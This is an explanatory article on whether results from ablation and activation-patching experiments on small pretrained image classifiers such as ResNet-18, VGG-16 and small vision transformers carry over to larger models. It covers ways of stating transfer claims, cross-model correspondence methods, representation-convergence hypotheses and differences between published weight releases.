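# Whether findings from interventions on small pretrained vision networks transfer to larger models

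## Interventions on pretrained image classifiers and why small ones are used

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Researchers often study how such a network works through interventions, in which they change one of its internal signals or some of its weights (the parameter values that training produced) and measure the change in the output without retraining. Most use small pretrained networks, whose weights anyone can download. The networks that people most want to understand are larger and were trained on other data and for other objectives, so an experiment on a small network alone cannot show whether its result holds in a larger one.

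The usual list of categories comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes the annual competition, begun in 2010, that made 1,000 of these categories the standard test of object recognition. A classifier for this test gives each image one score per category and predicts the category with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the prediction matches the label. Top-5 accuracy also counts an image as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The public validation set holds 50,000 images, 50 per category. Researchers usually report the damage from an intervention in percentage points, the difference between the accuracies with and without it. A drop from 80% to 78% is two points, or a net loss of 1,000 correct predictions on the validation set. The loss is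 net because an intervention tends to correct a few predictions while it spoils others.

### Where one can intervene

Each layer of a classifier computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. An activation is the number, or array of numbers, that one part of the network produces for a given image. In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters across their input and compute a weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces a two-dimensional map of numbers called a channel. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues treated a whole channel as one unit in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018); in layers without such maps, a unit is a single neuron. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 units, followed by three layers in which every neuron connects to every output of the layer before.

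In a plain stack like this, anything one layer fails to pass on is lost to all later layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a different design, the residual network, which repeats a short group of layers, called a block, many times. Each block computes a function F(x) of its input x and passes on the sum F(x) + x. The running sum across blocks is called the residual stream. Setting F(x) to zero removes only that block's contribution, so later blocks still receive x, including everything that earlier blocks added to it.

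Vision transformers keep the residual stream and drop most of the convolution. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, or token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. They put one more in front, the class token, whose final state feeds the classification layer. Each layer then makes two additions to the residual stream z:

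z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(norm(z′)) + z′

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, attention mixes information between tokens, and the MLP (a small two-layer network) processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each count as a block under the definition above, but some authors use "block" for the pair, so anyone making a claim about "removing a block" has to specify which meaning they intend.

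An experimenter can therefore change a unit, a block's output before it joins the residual stream, the residual stream at one token after a chosen layer, or the weights. Another possible target is a feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of units, sometimes just one) that responds to a describable property of the image, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out one computation. In the network InceptionV1, for example, a car detector combines car windows in the upper part of its input with wheels in the lower part. The same network has a unit that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, so units and features are not always the same.

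### One ablation and one patch, step by step

An ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over many images, or with its value on a random image (the choice affects the result, and a later section deals with it). The method comes from neuroscience, where, as Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, recount, researchers damage tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Take one photograph of a ski resort and a VGG-16 unit that responds to snow:

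1. Run the photograph through the unmodified network. Record the unit's activation, a small map of numbers, and save the output scores.
2. Run the same photograph again. When the computation reaches that unit, overwrite its map with zeros.
3. Let the remaining layers run on the altered array, with every weight as it was.
4. Compare the new score for "ski resort" with the saved one.

Step 2 takes a few lines of code. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) used forward hooks, which are functions that run whenever a given layer finishes and can change its output.

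A single image is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the procedure over a whole test set. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at recognizing ski resorts, using training images for the ranking and held-out images for the test. The top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When those four were set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). When the top 20 were set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

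Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another, chosen input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched a vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes on an empty background. Their source image contained a square and a rectangle, and the network's answer was 2. The target image was the same picture without the rectangle, and the answer was 1. One of their patches went as follows:

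1. Run the source image and save the vector at every token after every layer.
2. Run the target image up to some layer, and there overwrite the vector at the square's position with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run.
4. Record the score for "2" minus the score for "1", then repeat with the next layer.

In the middle layers, this patch flipped the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square is present in both images. By then, the vector at the square's position must have carried information about the rest of the picture, which later layers used. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across the 20 image pairs they patched.

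Ablating the square's vector by setting it to zero would have destroyed all the information in it, including colour, position and count. A patch changes only what differs between the two inputs, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it over ablation for that reason. The paper also notes that the direction of patching matters. Copying an activation from the intact input into the altered one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can disagree.

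### Why an intervention supports a causal claim

Suppose a unit is active whenever a picture contains trees. Trees are common in pictures of ski resorts, so the unit's activity will correlate with the answer "ski resort" even if no later layer uses it. Observation alone cannot show whether the unit affects the answer. In an intervention, the experimenter sets the unit's activation while keeping the image and the weights fixed, so any change in the output must come from the change in activation.

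The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct count from a single token's vector. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same tokens, but patching them flipped the prediction. A probe could recover the count from the class token by the middle layers, but patching that token affected the answer only in the last layers.

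An older dispute about single units shows that researchers can still misread an intervention. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for one class, then ablated it. Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the more selective units even tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.43). This seemed to weaken the case for studying units because they respond to something recognisable. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) then measured accuracy class by class. Removing one unit that responds to beds from the network AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Both findings hold, because with 365 classes a heavy loss on two or three of them barely changes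 the average.

An intervention shows only that changing a particular activation changes a particular output in one network, with its given weights and on the images tested. It does not by itself show that any damage came from losing what that part of the network computed, since a random disturbance of equal size at the same place might have done as much harm. It also does not show what would happen in another network.

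### Why small public networks became the usual test objects

AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), had five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026); GoogLeNet, which interpretability researchers call InceptionV1, won in 2014 with 6.7%, just ahead of VGG at 7.3%, and ResNet won in 2015 with 3.57%. Researchers began intervening on these kinds of networks a few years later. Zhou and colleagues used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, Morcos and colleagues used a 50-layer ResNet, and Meyes and colleagues used VGG-19. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, chiefly those of InceptionV1. Later studies used small vision transformers. Kousar and Zia, for instance, ablated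 the attention modules of DeiT-Small, which has 12 attention layers and a top-1 accuracy of 79.85%. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls the study of vision transformers' internal mechanisms "still emerging", though *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports circuits for recognising specific classes in several of these models.

Researchers use these networks mostly for practical reasons. The weights are public, so anyone can repeat an experiment on exactly the same network, and everyone can compare results on the same 50,000 validation images. The networks also need little compute. Kousar and Zia evaluated one small network on all 50,000 images in about two minutes with NVIDIA T4 cards, which are modest by current standards. At that speed, 512 separate ablations would take about 17 hours.

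Existing work on a network attracts further research on it. OpenAI built Microscope, a public collection of visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in several much-studied vision networks, and compared these networks to the "model organisms" of biology. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects wheels can quickly look it up there. Microscope also gave each neuron its own link, partly to end confusion over which of five versions of InceptionV1 a claim was about.

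Researchers use small networks because they are convenient, but that convenience is not evidence that they are representative of larger ones. Biologists also chose the fruit fly for convenience, and then had to check which results held in mammals.

"Small" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to depth, parameters or computation. A 34-layer ResNet is deeper than VGG-19 but needs only 3.6 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with VGG-19's 19.6 billion. Among the original vision transformers, Base has 86 million parameters, Large 307 million and Huge 632 million. Base is now a common "small" test model, although it has more parameters than AlexNet did. Anyone who claims that a finding holds in larger models should say which measure of size they mean.

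### Three ways the target can differ

A finding may fail to carry over because the target network differs in size, in training recipe or in architecture.

Size is the easiest difference between models to isolate. Kaiming He and colleagues built residual networks with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers and trained them all the same way on the same 1.28 million images. If a result holds at 18 layers but fails at 152, the extra capacity is the likely cause.

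The training recipe (the data, objective, augmentation, schedule and regularisation) can change the outcome of an intervention even when the architecture stays the same. Morcos and colleagues trained identical networks on correct labels and on partly shuffled ones, and the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as more units were ablated. They also trained 200 networks of one design on the same unmodified data, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

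A finding about one architecture may have no obvious counterpart in another. For example, a claim about one channel of a convolutional layer does not translate directly to a vision transformer, whose natural units are tokens, attention modules and MLP neurons. Researchers first have to restate the claim in terms of something both networks have, such as a feature. They then need experiments to test the universality hypothesis, which is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

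Many comparisons of practical interest change model size, training data and architecture at once. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from images paired with captions instead of ImageNet labels, and several of its versions are vision transformers. It matched the performance of a 50-layer ResNet but did better than existing systems on some harder test sets, including one made of sketches, so similar headline accuracy is poor evidence of similar internals. If a finding from an ImageNet ResNet failed in a large CLIP transformer, the failure alone would not show whether the size, the captions or the attention layers were responsible.

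The effects of model size and training recipe are hard to separate, even within one architecture. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, their Large transformer did worse than the smaller Base model. The two were about level with the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection, and the larger models showed their full advantage only with 303 million images. Developers therefore have good reason to train their biggest networks on more data, so a small published network and a big one may well also differ in training recipe.

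## Stating what is supposed to transfer

In a hypothetical example, a researcher sets one unit of a ResNet-18 to zero, and accuracy on ImageNet's "sports car" class falls from 80% to 60%. The unit is in the sixth of the network's eight blocks. It responds most strongly to wheels, and its largest positive weights come from units that respond to curves. The researcher writes that the finding should transfer to a ResNet-152 with the same training recipe. This claim could mean at least five different things, and an experiment could confirm some of them while refuting others.

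### Five claims in one sentence

The researcher may mean only that ResNet-152 has a wheel feature somewhere. The unit's number doesn't help find it, because the order of channels within a layer is arbitrary and ResNet-152 has 1,024 channels where ResNet-18 has 256. The search has to cover directions as well as single units. Linear probes test for such directions, so if they failed in every layer to tell pictures with wheels from otherwise similar pictures without them, that would refute the claim.

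A successful match is harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues warn that two features, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies, can correlate strongly and still differ in an important way. For wheels, the researcher would need pictures that separate the candidate features, such as round plates or cars with their wheels removed.

A second claim is that the feature sits at a similar relative depth in the larger model. Testing this requires defining depth in advance. Residual networks group their blocks into four stages, each working at a coarser image resolution than the last. In ResNet-18, the sixth of eight blocks is 75% of the way through the network and also ends the third stage. In ResNet-152, which has 50 blocks, the 75% point falls at block 37 or 38, but the third stage ends at block 47. A wheel feature that first appears at block 46 would therefore refute the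 claim if depth means the fraction of blocks passed, but roughly confirm it if depth is measured by stage.

The researcher may instead mean that removing the counterpart does similar damage. If zeroing it lowers accuracy on sports cars by only two points, this claim is false, even though the feature exists and is where expected. Larger networks may lose less from any one removal, which a later section examines. The claim also needs to specify how close the two drops must be to count as similar. If a 20-point drop in the small network on 50 validation images comes from ten images going from right to wrong and none the other way, its standard error is about 6 points, and a 12-point drop in the larger network would not clearly differ from it.

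Similar damage is also weak evidence of a similar mechanism. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they built the circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Their neuron-level circuits were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it. A researcher who wants to claim more than that a unit matters should therefore also report the damage to unrelated classes. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 20 points on both sports cars and teapots would not count as a counterpart.

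The claim about wiring is that the larger network builds its wheel feature from similar inputs. It is false if the counterpart's largest input weights come from, say, texture units and hardly any come from curve units. Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard, which is to find analogous features in several layers of several models and then show that the same weight structure connects them in each. Requiring a one-to-one match of parts may be too strict for networks of different sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) calls such a requirement too restrictive for language models and instead uses a learned mapping to predict the target model's circuit from the source model's. In vision, a similarly loose wiring claim might allow one curve unit in ResNet-18 to correspond to several in ResNet-152.

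Finally, the researcher may mean that the method transfers. The method here, which Bau and colleagues used for ski resorts, ranks units by how much accuracy on one class drops when each is removed. It fails in ResNet-152 if no unit's removal lowers that accuracy more than a suitable control does. That could happen even if the wheel feature is present, because removing one unit would barely affect a feature spread over 30. The method could also succeed and pick out a unit for spoilers or number plates, in which case nothing about wheels has transferred.

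The claims about depth and wiring make sense only if a similar feature exists, but the claim about the method can hold even if all the others fail. A falsifiable statement would include both the claim and its threshold, for instance, "In a ResNet-152 trained with this recipe, some unit in the third stage responds to wheels, and zeroing it lowers accuracy by at least 10 points on sports cars and by less than 2 points on average on other classes."

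### Trott's axes of correspondence

Researchers who study language models have run into the same problem. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. His usual example is the attention head. An attention module has several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens draw information from which. A paper might report that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 track noun phrases. In his essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott points out that there is basically no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this job after retraining from a different random start, though the layer might stay the same. He borrows his solution from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells across different brains by function, connections, timing and other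 properties. He proposes five such axes for comparing models.

| Axis | What has to match in two language models | The same claim about the invented wheel unit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Both have heads that do the same job | Both have a unit that responds to wheels and whose removal hurts the same class |
| Positional | The heads sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Both units sit near the end of the third stage |
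| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | Both units come to prefer wheels after a similar number of training images |
| Relational | The heads interact with other parts in the same way | Both units take input from curve units and feed car units |
| Configurational | The heads occupy the same region of weight-space | The weights into both units form the same pattern |

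The functional axis combines two of the claims about the wheel unit, that the feature exists and that removing it causes damage. These are worth keeping separate in vision because a network can contain a feature and barely depend on it. Trott considers function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one, and compares this to evolution, where different systems often reach the same goal in different ways. Agreement on other axes adds confidence that the mechanism is the same.

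Two of the axes are awkward to test in vision. The developmental axis requires checkpoints from the middle of training, and Trott concedes that most models come without them. The configurational axis works best in a network's first layer, where researchers can view the filters as small images and compare them by eye. In deeper layers, shuffling the channels changes the weights but not what the network computes, so researchers must match channels before comparing patterns. Networks of different widths also don't share a weight space at all.

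Trott tried two of his axes on Pythia, a family of English language models whose developers released training checkpoints and several random seeds. (The seed sets the random starting weights.) He used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 checkpoints of each. He looked for "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. His score for a head h on a sentence of n tokens was the average attention to the preceding token:

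R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to token j.

In all four model sizes, 1-back attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The position of the heads was much less consistent than their timing. In the 14M model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and across sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

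This is an easy case by design. The heads are simple and useful, and the models share an architecture and training data, so Trott describes the test as something like a lower bound on how tractable the problem is. He measured only where the heads attend and never removed one, so the experiment does not test the functional axis, but it is a good reason to treat position as a separate claim. If the location of such a simple part varies between seeds of one small model, a wheel unit's shift of a few blocks between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 may be due to chance in training as much as to size. A second ResNet-18 trained from another seed would show how much movement to expect from chance.

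### Testing for a shared explanation

A bigger claim is that two networks solve a task in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without first identifying the algorithm either network uses. They use "interpretation" to mean a human-understandable description of the algorithm a network follows on one task. Many different circuits can fit one interpretation, and one circuit can fit several, so comparing one circuit with another gives only weak evidence about whether two networks share an interpretation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

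Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some:

1. In network A, find parts whose removal does not affect the output on the task.
2. Alter those parts to produce variants of A. The variants should share A's interpretation, since only irrelevant parts have changed. Do the same for network B.
3. Check whether two variants of A have more similar activations than a variant of A and a variant of B. The measure of distance is how badly a linear map converts one set of activations into the other, in both directions.
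4. Repeat this n times, each time also making the comparison from B's side, and count the times s that the variants from the same network were closer.

The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the two networks share an interpretation, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other than to variants of the other network, s is 2n and the score is 0.

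Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 small transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected similarity between different algorithms of the same type.

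Sun and Toneva then tested real language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and that two GPT-2 models use another. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva found Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B equivalent, and conclude that interpreting the smaller one would be enough for this task.

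Someone working on a small vision network would like this kind of justification, but the demonstration is weaker than it sounds. Sun and Toneva chose which parts to alter by using circuits that others had already found, including in the large model. They argue that their method needs only a list of unimportant parts, which is easier to get than a full circuit, but in this test the full circuits were already available. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva offer only a possible explanation.

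The mathematics sets a further limit. They prove an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations, which in outline is

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

Here κ measures how far apart two implementations of one interpretation can be. A vague interpretation, such as "it recognises cars from their parts", has many very different implementations, so its κ is large and even identical activations would guarantee little about equivalence. But Sun and Toneva prove that a large enough gap between activations rules out near-equivalence if the error terms are small and the step from circuit to activations is stable.

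Congruity does not identify the shared interpretation. The experimenter's choice of alterations determines the level of detail at which it compares two networks, and each result covers only one task. Sun and Toneva report no vision experiments, though they say that nothing in the framework depends on the type of input. For the invented finding, the task might be to tell sports cars from other vehicles. A high score would be a reason to study ResNet-18 in place of ResNet-152 on that task, but it would not locate the wheel unit in the larger network or predict how much removing it would hurt performance.

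### How much transfer to expect

Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020 as a speculative claim that might turn out false. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several architectures. They suspected from this that the hypothesis was likely true, but left open whether such features were typical.

They described three possibilities. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for each entry in any new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. In the intermediate case, some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others afresh for each model. This case is the hardest to study without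 a list of separate claims like the one above, because whether findings transfer would depend on the claim.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the more definite claim that networks with different data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons why scale should drive this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than work for only a few. A bigger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks favour simple solutions, a bias that Huh and colleagues think grows with size. If they are right, two large networks should resemble each other more than two small ones do.

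Huh and colleagues describe a representation f by its kernel, the table of inner products K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ over pairs of inputs, which shows which inputs the network treats as similar. To compare two networks, they find each input's k nearest neighbours in both and compute the average share in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks were more aligned with each other than those that did badly. Vision and language models also became more aligned as they improved, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs, this is well above the roughly 0.01 expected for unrelated representations, but it means that fewer than two neighbours in ten agree on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong alignment.

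Even perfect alignment would not show that the invented finding transfers. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors together mixes the units but leaves every inner product, and therefore the kernel, unchanged. Two networks with identical kernels would both have a wheel direction, but the second might have no wheel unit. The kernel also contains no information about how later layers use that direction, so we cannot use it to predict the damage from removing the direction.

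The evidence for convergence has since weakened somewhat. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks are bigger. With a fixed number of images, wider layers look more similar by chance on measures that use all pairs of images at once. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image went with which caption, recomputing the score many times, and counting only the excess over the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correction reduced the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a popular global measure, but left it near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude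 that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, though not on the distances between them, and regard this as a refinement of the hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixed up two distinctions, whether a measure is local or global and whether it captures which inputs are related or by how much. The paper introduces a global measure that captures only which inputs are related. It links all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible tree, then counts the links that the two trees share. This measure also rose with model ability after the same correction, and agreement weakened at both the local and global scales as distances were required to match more closely. Networks therefore seem to converge on which inputs are related rather than by how much. Both corrections were tested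 mainly between vision and language, so they bear only indirectly on comparisons between two image classifiers. The warning about size applies to any comparison of a small network with a large one, since an uncorrected score may be high merely because the large network is wide and deep.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many networks align but disputes the reason. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet but not red. On this view, a system's representations are a compromise among its constraints, which for a network are its architecture, training data and objective. Two systems align where their constraints overlap. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart and one trained to find tumours detect different things, but neither has a worse model of the world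 than the other.

The two positions disagree most clearly about differences between systems. Bosch and colleagues argue that if all good systems approach one optimum, whatever two systems do not share should be error or noise. They point to differences that look systematic. Species in overlapping environments have very different senses, and most classically trained vision networks rely on texture where humans rely more on shape. They also object to the sample behind claims of convergence. Most of the vision networks in it are convolutional networks or transformers, trained on photographs that people took of human surroundings and on categories that people named. Such networks may converge because they share a human Umwelt. To find out, researchers would have to compare models whose data, objectives and designs differ much more.

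The argument about sampling is the stronger of the two. Differences between bees and humans are weak evidence about two ResNets, and a defender of convergence can reply that today's networks have not yet reached the optimum. Bosch and colleagues doubt that more capacity would remove the differences (a bee with a bigger brain would not acquire human representations), though they treat this as a theoretical question. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute at present. They allow that constraints can overlap "on a deeper structural level", so almost any alignment could count as overlap unless someone measures the overlap beforehand.

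Both views predict a feature similar to the wheel unit in a ResNet-152 with the same training recipe, so finding one would not favour either. A large network trained on medical scans would be more informative, because detecting wheels would be of little help in its task. The Umwelt view predicts no wheel feature there at any size, but Huh and colleagues would not necessarily predict one either, since they restrict their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks. The views disagree about large general-purpose networks with different data and objectives, where Huh and colleagues expect differences to fade with scale and Bosch and colleagues expect some to persist.

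## Choosing the architecture and the weights

To test the claim about the wheel unit, the researcher needs a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-152 trained with the same recipe. Such a pair is available only if developers have published one. The architecture's name is not enough to choose the weights, because two files labelled "ResNet-50" can hold networks that differ by almost five percentage points in accuracy and whose units respond to different things.

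### What the usual candidates allow

| Network | Parameters | What researchers know about its units | Skip connections | Larger siblings with the same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61M | Zhou and colleagues ablated units in a version trained on scenes | No | None |
| VGG-16 | 138M | Bau and colleagues ablated units in a version trained on scenes | No | VGG-19, which is only slightly larger |
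| InceptionV1 | 7M | Olah and colleagues described many features and some circuits | No | None; later Inception networks change the design |
| ResNet-18 | 12M | Little | Yes | ResNet-34 |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | Automatic labels for many units | Yes | ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 |
| DeiT-Small | 22M | Little; Kousar and Zia ablated its attention modules | Yes | DeiT-Base |
| ViT-B | 86M | Some circuits for particular classes | Yes | Large and Huge, in some releases |
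| CLIP encoders | varies | Some | Yes | Several sizes trained on the same captions |
| DINOv2 encoders | 22M and up | Little | Yes | None, strictly speaking |

Networks whose units are well understood rarely come in larger versions. InceptionV1 has the best-documented units, but it suits questions about universality better than questions about size. The ResNets come in five sizes, but their block design changes between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Each block has two convolutional layers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. In ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, each block has three, and its output is four times as wide. ResNet-152 therefore differs from ResNet-50 only in depth, but from ResNet-18 in block design as well.

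Experimenters can remove whole blocks of a ResNet or a transformer because skip connections carry the residual stream past each block. In VGG-16, which has no skip connections, they mostly remove single units or small groups.

The CLIP and DINOv2 encoders have no output layer for the ImageNet categories. An experimenter has to add one, either by training a linear classifier or, with CLIP, by comparing images with written category names, and the measured damage depends partly on that choice. DINOv2's developers trained the largest version first and then trained the smaller ones to imitate it, so the largest differs from the others in training method as well as size. Some of the larger DINOv2 versions also develop high-norm tokens, which a later section covers.

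For nearly all these networks, the main libraries offer weights from only one training run per recipe. Measuring how much a result varies between seeds therefore requires training the networks oneself, which takes little compute when the images are small. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks in one to three hours on a single data-centre GPU.

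### One name, several networks

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50. The layers and the 1,000 categories are the same for both, but PyTorch's documentation lists a top-1 accuracy of 76.130% for the first set, IMAGENET1K_V1, and 80.858% for the second, IMAGENET1K_V2. With the second set, the network correctly classifies about 2,360 more photographs in the validation set.

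The improvement came from the training recipe. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that the original weights were trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and the second release for 600. Chou and colleagues add that torchvision's second releases often use stronger augmentation, which distorts the training images in more ways, or label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence.

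Another library, timm, distributes further versions and puts the name of the weights after a dot, as in resnet50.a1_in1k. Dreyer and colleagues report that a1 was trained for 600 epochs and a2 for 300. The phrase "a pretrained ResNet-50" alone could therefore refer to any of at least four networks.

Using default weights can also confound model size with training recipe. Torchvision has a second release of weights, trained with a newer recipe, for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, but only the first release for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Someone who loads the default weights for ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 therefore gets the old recipe for the small network and the new one for the large network, and may mistake an effect of the recipe for an effect of size. PyTorch's documentation also warns that the default, "best available" weights may change between versions, so the same line of code could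 later load different weights.

### How two releases differ inside

Chou and colleagues compared two sets of weights for each of 20 torchvision architectures. They studied the penultimate layer, whose output feeds the classification layer. There, the activation vectors for all images of one class form a cloud, and the easier it is to separate the clouds, the easier the classes are to tell apart. Chou and colleagues express the difficulty as

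N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

N is the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can randomly project the activations and still have at least an even chance of separating the clouds with a flat boundary. P is the number of classes, and R is the spread of each cloud relative to its centre. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which images of one class differ, giving more weight to the images that matter most for separating the classes. Ψ, the utility, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses a cloud without making it easier to separate.

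For each set of weights, Chou and colleagues drew two classes with 50 images each and computed these quantities, repeating the process 100 times. They counted two releases as different only if D and Ψ both differed in the same direction by more than the combined standard errors. Both were higher in the first release for 13 architectures and higher in the second for one, a wide version of ResNet-50. (The paper's text gives these counts as 14 and one, but its table and totals fit 13 and one.) The ordinary ResNet-50, a popular test network, is among the 20 architectures but missing from that table, so it probably showed no clear difference.

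| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective dimension | Utility | Accuracy on aircraft types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.31 → 82.28 | 9.48 → 9.14 | 0.920 → 0.910 | 35.47 → 23.16 |
| RegNet_Y (1.6GF) | 77.95 → 80.88 | 11.06 → 8.60 | 0.933 → 0.909 | 42.75 → 25.86 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 78.47 → 81.60 | 9.19 → 10.59 | 0.914 → 0.925 | 27.64 → 28.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.87 → 85.30 | 9.56 → 8.86 | 0.956 → 0.928 | 43.05 → 50.10 |

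The last column comes from a test of how useful the activations are for new categories. Chou and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear probe on its penultimate layer for each of nine other datasets, including one that covers 100 types of aircraft. They predicted that the release with the higher D and Ψ would do better, and were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the release with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been correct 37% of the time across all 20 architectures.

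This forecast is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the first release would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. The other seven correct answers all come from the wide ResNet-50. Still, the table is good evidence that a second release usually differs internally from the first. ResNet-152, for example, gained four points on ImageNet and lost 12 on aircraft. Chou and colleagues suspect that the newer recipes produce features too specialised to the ImageNet categories. They did not intervene on any network, so it remains unknown how the damage from an ablation differs between releases.

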